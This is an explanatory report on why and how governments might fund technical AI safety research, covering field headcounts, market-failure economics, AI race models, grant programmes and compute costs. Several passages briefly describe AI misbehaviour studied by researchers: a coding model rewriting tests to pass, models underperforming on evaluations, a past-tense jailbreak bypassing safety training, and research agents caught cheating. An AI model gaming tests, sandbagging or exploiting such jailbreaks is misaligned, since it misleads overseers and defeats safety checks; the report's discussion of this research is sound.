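# Government Incentives for Technical AI Safety Research: Compute Costs, Model Access and Uncertain Breakthroughs

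## Why governments are asked to pay for AI safety research

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems do what people intend, stay under human control and fail in predictable ways. AI companies, universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes do this work, and for most of the field's short history companies and philanthropists have paid for it. The case for governments paying more is based mostly on the economics of research, which economists worked out decades ago.

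AI safety research has several branches, though people divide them differently. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended. Developers can only train on what they can measure, so a coding assistant rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to rewrite the tests. An alignment researcher would look for a training method that removes this shortcut. Interpretability researchers look inside the model, for instance for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies deliberate falsehoods but not honest mistakes. Control research assumes that alignment may have failed. For example, a company might use a trusted older, weaker model to read all the code a newer model writes and pass anything odd to a human. Robustness research deals with strange or hostile inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes work in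 which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. This is difficult because, in experiments, some models have scored below their real ability when tested.

### How big the field is

Nobody keeps an official count of technical AI safety staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It lists 67 active organisations with about 600 full-time technical staff, compared with an estimated 300 staff in 2022. Roughly 130 of the 600 work in university groups. The largest entry is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with 50 people that tests AI models and funds safety research. The nonprofits include METR, which runs evaluations, and Redwood Research, which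 works on AI control.

These numbers are rough estimates. The analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they described as an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low, though the analyst attributed part of the revision to a change of method. The company numbers (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI) look weakest. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, separately counted safety staff at those three companies and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the total as about 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4 percent, with roughly 200 at OpenAI. The two OpenAI figures are too far apart to cover the same kind of job. Replacing the 85 people at the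 three companies with Olson's total would bring the field to nearly 900, but some of the additions may work on policy or content moderation.

Funding is even harder to measure. The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of philanthropic funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of $9 million for the whole field in 2017. The recent totals include policy and training programmes as well as technical research, and they count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Some of the 2026 entries are little more than extrapolation, such as the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which comes from doubling its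 figure for the first half-year. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won that sum in commitments during 2025.

The main missing figure is how much AI companies spend on their own safety teams and the computing power those teams use. Finke tried to estimate this indirectly in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, using a language model to judge from their titles which of 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about safety. Anthropic's share of safety posts appeared to fall steeply, until a reader pointed out that the company puts many of them on a separate site. A more basic problem is that companies publish much of their safety work but very little of what makes their best models stronger, so counting publications cannot show how they divide their effort.

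### Why markets might fund too little

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value before seeing it, and after seeing it they have no need to pay. Anyone who does buy it can copy it for almost nothing. Patents give only partial protection, because using an idea tends to reveal it and staff who change jobs take it with them. The firm that pays for a discovery therefore collects only part of its value. Whatcom Community College's textbook chapter *Positive Externalities and Public Goods* puts the original inventor's share at a third to a half of the total benefit. Ideas may leak faster than usual in AI, where rivals rapidly copy and reverse-engineer one another's advances, according to legal commentators in Lawfare.

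Society gains most if a research result is free to everyone once it exists, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Safety research has this problem. A company that publishes a way to catch deceptive models gives it to its competitors, but if it keeps the method secret, their models stay as dangerous as before. Research also has a benefit that no single firm has reason to count. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that each sound idea multiplies the ways of combining it with others, so a result may make later research more productive.

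Arrow also expected firms to be reluctant to fund research because a project may produce nothing. Insurance against failure would not solve this, since it would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large company can spread the risk across many projects, so this part of the argument is weaker for Google than for a nonprofit of ten people. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research. The economist Richard Nelson had made a related argument in 1959, that basic research leads to inventions nobody can foresee, many of which will be of no use to the firm that paid for it. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson thought most of the argument had held up, except that firms had turned out to be able to patent some basic results.

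The argument so far would also apply to research on better batteries, but AI safety differs because the harm can fall on people other than the developer. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears most of the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a typical market failure. A company has less reason to spend money preventing harm that is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. Courts could in principle make the developer pay, but it remains unclear how well existing liability law can do so when developers, app builders and users all contributed to the harm.

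Competition can also discourage safety research, because it uses the same engineers and chips as the work that makes models more capable. A company that does more safety research may therefore fall behind its competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In the model, more of the industry's resources go to speed as more firms join the race. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

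Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the contest for commercial leadership from the harm each lab imposes on the others. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes the best human scientists. A common rule would extend that to 69 months. The contest explains about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and about 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. Gan took the main inputs from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model so that labs would race at the assumed speed, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the estimates in months.

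Competition does not always end this way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two profit-maximising firms can both pause without government intervention if neither is ahead and their models are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes wait so they can learn from a rival's experiments. There is little evidence from human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, but the researchers had not preregistered that analysis, and the risk in their game fell on the player who took it, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

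The race between labs also supports limits on the speed of AI development at least as much as it supports a subsidy for safety research. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent, while an agreement to slow down reduces it to 4 percent.

### A project that nobody will pay for

A made-up example shows how these problems combine. Three AI companies have the same flaw in their models. A $30 million research project has a one-in-four chance of finding a fix, which would save each company $60 million and people outside the companies $240 million. On average, the project is worth $15 million to each company and $60 million to outsiders. Whichever company runs it also loses $10 million of business to the other two while its engineers are busy. This loss costs society nothing, since the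 other two companies gain the same amount.

| Who decides | Expected benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | $15m | $40m | −$25m |
| The three companies together | $45m | $30m | +$15m |
| Society | $105m | $30m | +$75m |

No company will fund the project alone, though each would like another to do so. They could still agree to split the cost. But if the research cost rose to $50 million, even a joint venture whose members cooperated perfectly would reject the project, although society would still gain $55 million on net. Companies can in principle use contracts to deal with knowledge spreading to other firms, but they have no similar reason to make contracts that account for harm to third parties.

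In the $30 million version, a government could get the research done by offering one company slightly more than $25 million. If the fix were worth $200 million to that company, it would do the research unaided, and the same subsidy would produce no extra research. Economists use the word additionality for research that would not have happened without a subsidy. A government usually cannot tell whether a project would go ahead without its money.

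### What companies will pay for anyway

The argument that markets underinvest in research needs qualifying, because they still fund a great deal of it. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* reports that American private research spending is $463 billion a year, compared with $138 billion from the public sector, but concludes that total spending is still well short of ideal. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), on government support for computing research, also weighs serious theoretical objections to subsidies but accepts the usual presumption that markets alone fund too little.

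AI safety is partly a matter of product quality. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer one. Competition strengthens this incentive because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. In Tsoy's economic model, this generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the underlying AI model also earns something from safety through the fees it can charge, but it captures only part of the gain, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

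Companies may also know better than a ministry which problems matter, since they see their models fail first. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the leading labs are best placed to do work that needs the strongest models and a lot of computing power. It also says that the labs have no advantage in many other kinds of research, and OpenAI backs this view with $7.5 million for an independent research fund run by UK AISI.

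Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects companies to fix failures that reduce their own revenue, such as poor customer service or crashing cars. That covers a good part of robustness research and the alignment work that makes a model obey its users. It also covers safety work with a large capability spillover, meaning work that makes the model more powerful as well as safer, since the company can sell the improvement. Kraprayoon expects this to leave gaps for governments in costly basic research on how unexpected abilities emerge, in defences against theft by hostile states, and in failures that arise when many companies' AI agents interact and nobody is clearly liable. To these we can add theory that would matter only if today's methods stop working, which is hard to justify to shareholders who have invested in those methods.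 We can also add independent checking, which outsiders need because a company can test its own model thoroughly and still have an interest in the results.

### Three difficulties and four instruments

Even where governments have good reason to pay for safety research, funding alone may not produce it. Experiments can need a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year, which rules out independent replication for almost everyone. The most capable models, known as frontier models, also belong to a few companies that keep stronger versions in-house than any they release, so even a well-funded academic may be unable to study the models that matter most. Nor can anyone predict when a line of research will succeed. OpenAI acknowledges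 that a breakthrough could change the nature of the alignment problem and which approaches to it are worthwhile.

Governments can respond in four broad ways. Upfront funding, such as a grant or contract, is paid before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. Payment by results, such as a prize or a promise to buy, is made only if somebody achieves a stated result. Aid in kind provides computing time or access to a model directly. Legal obligations require AI developers to do the research or pay for it, for example through a levy or a minimum share of compute.

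The choice of incentive matters most when research fails. A grant puts the loss on the government, which Arrow thought better able to bear such risks than firms, but it weakens researchers' incentive to succeed. A prize puts the loss on researchers, which preserves that incentive but excludes anyone who cannot afford to work for years unpaid. With aid in kind, the government bears the loss of the wasted chip-hours, but researchers must still find money for salaries. Under a legal obligation, the developer pays and has good reason to label its ordinary product work as safety research. The government must then tell the two apart. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers this harder than seeing how much compute a company uses.

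## Grants and government research programmes

Governments usually award upfront funding through a competition. Officials choose a topic, researchers propose projects, and reviewers pick the ones that look most useful. In AI safety, for example, Britain's Alignment Project has completed one round and named its winners. The American programme AI Forge opened in June 2026 and has taken applications, but its public pages still listed no awards in November.

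### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among the backers. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and several private funders joined later and brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

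Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects), though some of the support comes as cloud credits. This average is higher than UK AISI's earlier grants for protecting infrastructure and public services against AI risks, which were up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how researchers apply for funding. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. UK AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped with the plan and the costs.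 A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

About 7 percent of applicants succeeded, but a team that reached the shortlist had a better than even chance. Nearly all the rejections came at the first stage, when reviewers had the least information. A short first form spares hundreds of people from writing long proposals that will fail, and UK AISI had allowed only a week to sift the applications. But a short form is also more likely to screen out unfamiliar ideas, which is a drawback for a programme meant to attract people who had never worked on alignment.

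Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape behaviour. Their team will apply methods from that work to AI systems whose memory a designer can edit. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, using ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. AI companies would want those improvements for their own reasons, so this grant could have a sizeable capability spillover.

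UK AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. The timetable allowed 14 to 16 weeks from launch to decision, then up to two weeks to sign and about two more to start. With a month's work before the first payment, a team that applied on launch day could wait five months for money. Unlike a university, a new nonprofit may not be able to cover salaries for that long.

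The second round has not happened. When UK AISI announced the winners, it said applications would reopen in the summer, and in March 2026 its *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the date. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". It promised other academic grants but gave no reason. The change probably mattered more than the size of the grants to anyone who had spent the spring recruiting a team or preparing a bid. Researchers deciding whether to move into a new field need some confidence that funding will continue after the first award.

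### AI Forge

AI Forge is a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. They work with CAISI, the government's AI testing and standards centre. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform.

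The agencies began by identifying research questions at a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop led to 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, control and robustness against attack, which DARPA's *AI Forge* describes in detail. One challenge is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without seeing inside the model. Another is to build a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, that would contain even an untrustworthy AI agent.

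DARPA argues for public money on the grounds that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, which is only partly convincing. A company that sells AI agents to banks already needs good sandboxes and defences against hackers. It has less reason to build tools that outsiders could use to establish that its model caused an accident.

The agencies planned to revise the list every six months, and the second version has nine challenges in four areas. It adds the problem of keeping control over AI systems that carry out their own research and experiments. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving field, but unsuccessful applicants may resubmit only if their idea fits the new list.

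Universities lead all AI Forge projects, which DARPA calls "project ventures". GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how they are selected. Riverside Research, which administers the programme, issues a call, and each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A governing council led by DARPA and NSF invites some teams to a pitch day and chooses the winners. They sign subcontracts with Riverside Research and have 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate. Allowing only one abstract reduces the council's workload, but a university with three strong groups must reject two of them before any outside expert has seen their ideas.

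DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June. It capped awards in the first cycle at $1.5 million, including overheads. DARPA wants universities to share what they produce, preferably under an open-source licence, so that other developers can use it. Free sharing is easier to ask for when the public pays, for the reasons Arrow gave. DARPA also limits the lead researchers to US citizens and permanent residents, and other foreign staff need approval. In an international field, these restrictions exclude some of the best candidates.

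Unlike an ordinary grant, AI Forge promises frontier-scale compute and models. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by the DARPA official who manages the programme, shows the AI companies as a scientific advisory board and lists compute and credits for frontier models among the inputs to the forum. Teams estimate what they need, and the cost does not count towards the cap. DARPA offers the companies a say in the research agenda, contact with talented students and the chance to "expand national security credibility".

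Nearly 130 universities answered the June request. In August the platform listed 129 participating institutions and no active ventures, and in November, after the first cycle had closed, it still listed no awards. Even if the council had chosen winners by then, a 12-month venture would produce results in late 2027 at the earliest.

### Other public programmes

Safeguarded AI is a bigger British programme than the Alignment Project and funds a narrower idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into it. Suppose engineers want an AI system to run part of a power grid. They write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen. The AI system then has to supply a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification. A computer can check the proof quickly, so nobody needs to trust the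 AI system. But the proof is about the model, so it doesn't rule out grid failures that the engineers left out of the model.

ARIA's *Funded projects* shows how much the parts of Safeguarded AI depend on one another. One group of mathematicians is defining the common language for these models and proofs, another is building the software platform, and others will apply both to real systems. Much of the remaining work would lose its basis if the language turned out to be unusable, whereas the failure of one of the Alignment Project's 60 grants would not stop the other 59. Some of the theory projects have already closed while others continue, and ARIA is now taking applications for cybersecurity work.

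The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of that goes to academics through CIFAR, a research charity that selects the projects, and the National Research Council handles work on the government's own priorities. Canada also contributed to the Alignment Project, which lets a smaller country take part in funding a large grant competition without running one. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office offered about €9 million in contracts in 2025 for technical help with enforcing the AI Act, including ways to assess the risk of losing control of a model. These contracts pay for tools the regulator has already described. More open-ended work has to go through Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, where a typical project needs partners from at least three countries, so teams are slow to assemble.

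### The American budget

American spending on CAISI is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make the centre permanent in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The money would still have to come from a separate appropriations law, and Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised.

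Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. The committee's chairman also wanted more. Even $100 million a year would not necessarily pay for much outside research, since CAISI mainly tests models and writes standards. American grants for safety research are more likely to come from NSF and DARPA. If AI Forge made ten awards a year at the first cycle's cap, they would cost $15 million a year, excluding compute.

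The same government spends far more on using AI and on science in general. NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative funds large scientific bets (Ruiz, *A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026). The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in one round (University of Florida, *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team will speed up*, 2026).

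The Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, has proposed redirecting 5 to 10 percent of existing AI research funds to safety. If the Energy Department did this with its Genesis projects, 14 to 28 of the 278 would become safety projects. Congress would not have to find new money, and agencies could use their existing review panels. But much ordinary machine-learning research makes models more reliable in some sense, so an agency under pressure to reach 5 percent could relabel projects it already funds. A target would need a definition of safety research strict enough to exclude most of that work, and a baseline showing what the agency spent on safety before the rule.

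### How a private funder compares

In 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation formerly called Sequent. Resolution works on alignment theory and closely related experiments, and uses AI systems for part of the reasoning. It describes $108 million of the grant as firm and $52 million as conditional on its hiring and its need for compute. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

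| Programme | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27m (about $36m) | 60 projects |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m (about $79m) | Several dependent groups of projects |
| CAISI, as in the House bill | $120m over six years | One agency |
| Resolution | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | One organisation |

The dollar figures for the British programmes use the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, which it gave as $7.5 million.

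The Alignment Project and Resolution differ more in size and flexibility than in speed. The Alignment Project planned to decide within eight to ten weeks of its deadline, which is respectable for an open competition. Resolution's committed funding alone is about three times the whole British round. It can pay for a full team, its compute and salaries well above academic norms, though not the equity that AI companies offer. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. The British government helped to build up an expert whom a private funder could then back on a scale that UK AISI's grants have not approached.

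*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that Coefficient Giving moves quickly because a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In one case, the foundation took 12 days from first discussion to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025.

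A ministry could copy some of this by paying in advance and making a few large awards instead of dozens of small ones. It would find it harder to give $160 million to someone its officials already knew, because losing applicants, auditors and legislators could all reasonably ask why nobody else had a chance to compete. A foundation that relies on its own contacts will also miss people. The Alignment Project heard from 466 institutions, and many of those applicants would never have spoken to Coefficient Giving. An open call is the better way to find unknown researchers. Governments have mostly used it to expand teams with a track record too, although a quick private decision is better for that.

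Large private grants also affect where public money is useful. If Coefficient Giving will fund any strong safety nonprofit within weeks, a government grant to the same nonprofit adds little. But a field with one dominant funder is vulnerable to that funder's decisions. Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, and if the foundation changed its mind, hardly any other funder is large enough to replace its support.

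### Developers who fund their own critics

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also back it. Critics can object that companies should not pay for research that may show their products to be unsafe. A sponsor can influence research without suppressing results, because researchers who hope for a second grant may avoid certain questions.

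Medicine offers the best evidence that this happens. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and device studies with and without company funding. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured its product, and ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the difference. The comparison with AI is loose. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own drug, whereas OpenAI paid into a pool that a government body manages. Most of the work that pool supports, such as a theory of how to design rules for AI systems, does not evaluate any company's model.

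However, the pool's rules could offer stronger protection. The final panel had to be independent of the research sponsors who had helped applicants, but the guidance also let each funder score applications by its own criteria and did not specify how much those scores would count. In a small field, advisers and applicants can also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, founded LawZero, one of the winners. The published selection process gave that board no vote, and excluding everyone with a connection would leave few qualified advisers.

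AI Forge involves the companies earlier. They helped write the challenges, and DARPA told universities that company experts might see their June submissions for technical review. Government agencies still choose the winners and provide the base funding. The companies are most likely to affect which questions get onto the list. Outsiders will find that hard to detect because nobody publishes the challenges that a workshop left out.

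Supporters of joint funding can reply that without OpenAI's share, the Alignment Project would have lost the equivalent of a dozen average grants. Companies that help choose research may also be more willing to use it, and safety methods protect people only if developers adopt them. Philanthropy is not free of the problem either. Resolution expects a wave of new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from the wealth created by Anthropic's stock-market listing, so money from AI companies may soon support much of the nonprofit field too. Taxes are one of the few large sources of funding that do not depend on the companies' generosity.

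The reply works for research that every developer wants to succeed. It is much weaker for evaluations that could delay a product, because a funder could lose money if the researchers do their job well. The Health Effects Institute in the United States has dealt with a similar conflict since 1980. It studies air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, usually in equal parts, and its sponsors do not select the studies or control what it publishes. An AI version would take away the funders' right to score applications and require them to commit their money for several years, so that one unwelcome finding could not end the programme.

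### Work that would have happened anyway

The other serious objection to grants is that they may pay for research that would have happened anyway. If half of the Alignment Project's grants did so, at an average of £450,000 each, the programme would spend £900,000 for every project it added. Governments seldom check whether projects need the money. The AI Security Institute asks applicants to a separate scheme, the *AISI Challenge Fund*, for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but applicants have every reason to claim this. The Alignment Project's five first-stage criteria did not include whether a project depended on the grant, and two of them, feasibility and a team with a good record, favour the applicants most likely to find money elsewhere.

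Nobody has measured how much research AI safety grants produce that would not have happened without them, but economists have done so in other fields by comparing applicants who barely won with those who barely lost. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) made this comparison for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent, probably because good scientists who missed out found other funding and carried on.

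*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found a much larger effect among small energy companies. A first government award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, and companies that were short of money gained most. Follow-on awards of about $1 million had much less effect. The two studies suggest that a grant adds most when the recipient cannot get funding elsewhere, and that the first grant matters more than later ones.

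Counting only what grant recipients produce can also miss much of the benefit. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined whole areas of medicine that received more NIH money than others because of quirks in the agency's rules. An extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents by private companies, and about half of these concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for. An alignment grant could likewise help people who never applied for it, though safety research has no measure of output as convenient as patent counts.

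A shortage of people makes additionality harder to achieve in AI safety. The field has perhaps 600 to 900 technical staff, so a sudden increase in funding may mostly raise their pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found this effect in American research generally and concluded that the usual estimates of what public spending achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Coefficient Giving's rapid growth makes the problem worse for any government that tries to hire or fund the same people.

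This favours grants that bring in researchers from other fields. Bergemann and Morris would have gone on doing economics without the Alignment Project, so the grant may not have increased research overall, but it probably increased research on AI alignment. However, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied NIH calls for work on particular topics and found that it took a great deal of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. The cancelled second round reduces the return on that money, because a mathematician who has spent a year learning about alignment may go back to mathematics when the grant ends.

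UK AISI could learn more at little cost by asking the 41 shortlisted teams that did not get funding, in two years' time, whether they had done the work anyway. The sample is small, and four weeks with an expert may have helped some of them find money elsewhere. But if 30 of the 41 had gone ahead, UK AISI would have good reason to spend its next budget on people no other funder was likely to support.

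## What safety research costs in computing power

Computing for a safety project can cost anywhere from a few dollars to tens of millions. Most of the difference depends on whether researchers use an existing model or train one from scratch, and on the model's size. The usual unit is the chip-hour, meaning one AI chip running for an hour. An hour on an H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, cost about $2.95 in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer H200 cost $6.88 and the B200 $9.52. These prices are approximate. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour and the typical advertised price at $3.53.

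### Theory with AI assistants

Theoretical research used to need almost no computing power. Theorists now use AI models to attempt proofs, look for counterexamples and check arguments, and providers charge for this by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Resolution, for instance, budgets for tokens and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

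The best available cost figures come from experiments in which AI agents do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

Theoretical research would probably cost more than $4 an hour, because an agent working on a proof has no training job to wait for, while one that runs experiments spends most of its time waiting for them to finish. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that improved a model by training it further. Their sessions lasted about 416 hours in total, but the agents were active for only 9 percent of that time. Inference cost $1,074, which is $2.60 per hour of session but about $29 per hour of activity. At $29 an hour, running an agent continuously would cost about $250,000 a year.

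People also have to check what the agents produce. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could raise their score by chance. Resolution argues that theory has an advantage here because it offers more ways to check whether an answer is right.

### Studying and adjusting existing models

Interpretability researchers need enough chips to run a model and record its internal activity. *SAFER* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into separate patterns people can try to label. It applied them to reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The autoencoder work took about 15 hours on a gaming graphics card. Training the reward models took another 150 hours, and training random ones for comparison took 270. Even at the H100 price, all 435 hours would cost less than $1,300.

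Memory is often a bigger problem than chip time. Each parameter, one of the learned numbers in a model, usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A model with 400 billion needs 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten H100s and leave no room to store the model's activity. Renting 16 H100s for a month would cost about $34,000. *SAFER* cites limited computing power as the reason it used only small models.

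Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of data. It can also be cheap. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety on answers they generate themselves, used two H100s for all its experiments. Two H100s rent for about $4,300 a month.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each attempt to fix a model took about 30 minutes of training on one H200, or about $3.40 at the November price. They studied ten alignment failures, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150. At these prices, a search of that size would cost about $500 for training and up to $960 for the agents, not counting scoring the results.

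Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports spending about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, including model training. The *Athanor* project, which was not safety research, used $10,800 of chip time. Its best score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000, so a funder could have paid about a quarter of the total and still seen most of the improvement.

### Training models from scratch

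Some questions require training a new model. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model still learns to help with bioweapons if its developers remove the relevant biology from its training text. To find out, the researcher has to train one model with that text and another without it. A standard approximation gives the cost of each run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

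The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 9.6 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it loses time waiting for data and for other chips. At a more realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 24 million chip-seconds, or about 6,700 chip-hours, which costs about $20,000 at $2.95 an hour.

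| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on four chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 100 | $300 | 1 day |
| 8 billion | 200 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 6,700 | $20,000 | 10 weeks |
| 70 billion | 1.75 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 510,000 | $1.5m | 15 years |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million | $74m | 700 years |

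The computing power needed for training rises so steeply because developers usually train bigger models on more text. At 25 tokens per parameter, a model eight times as big takes 64 times as much computing power to train.

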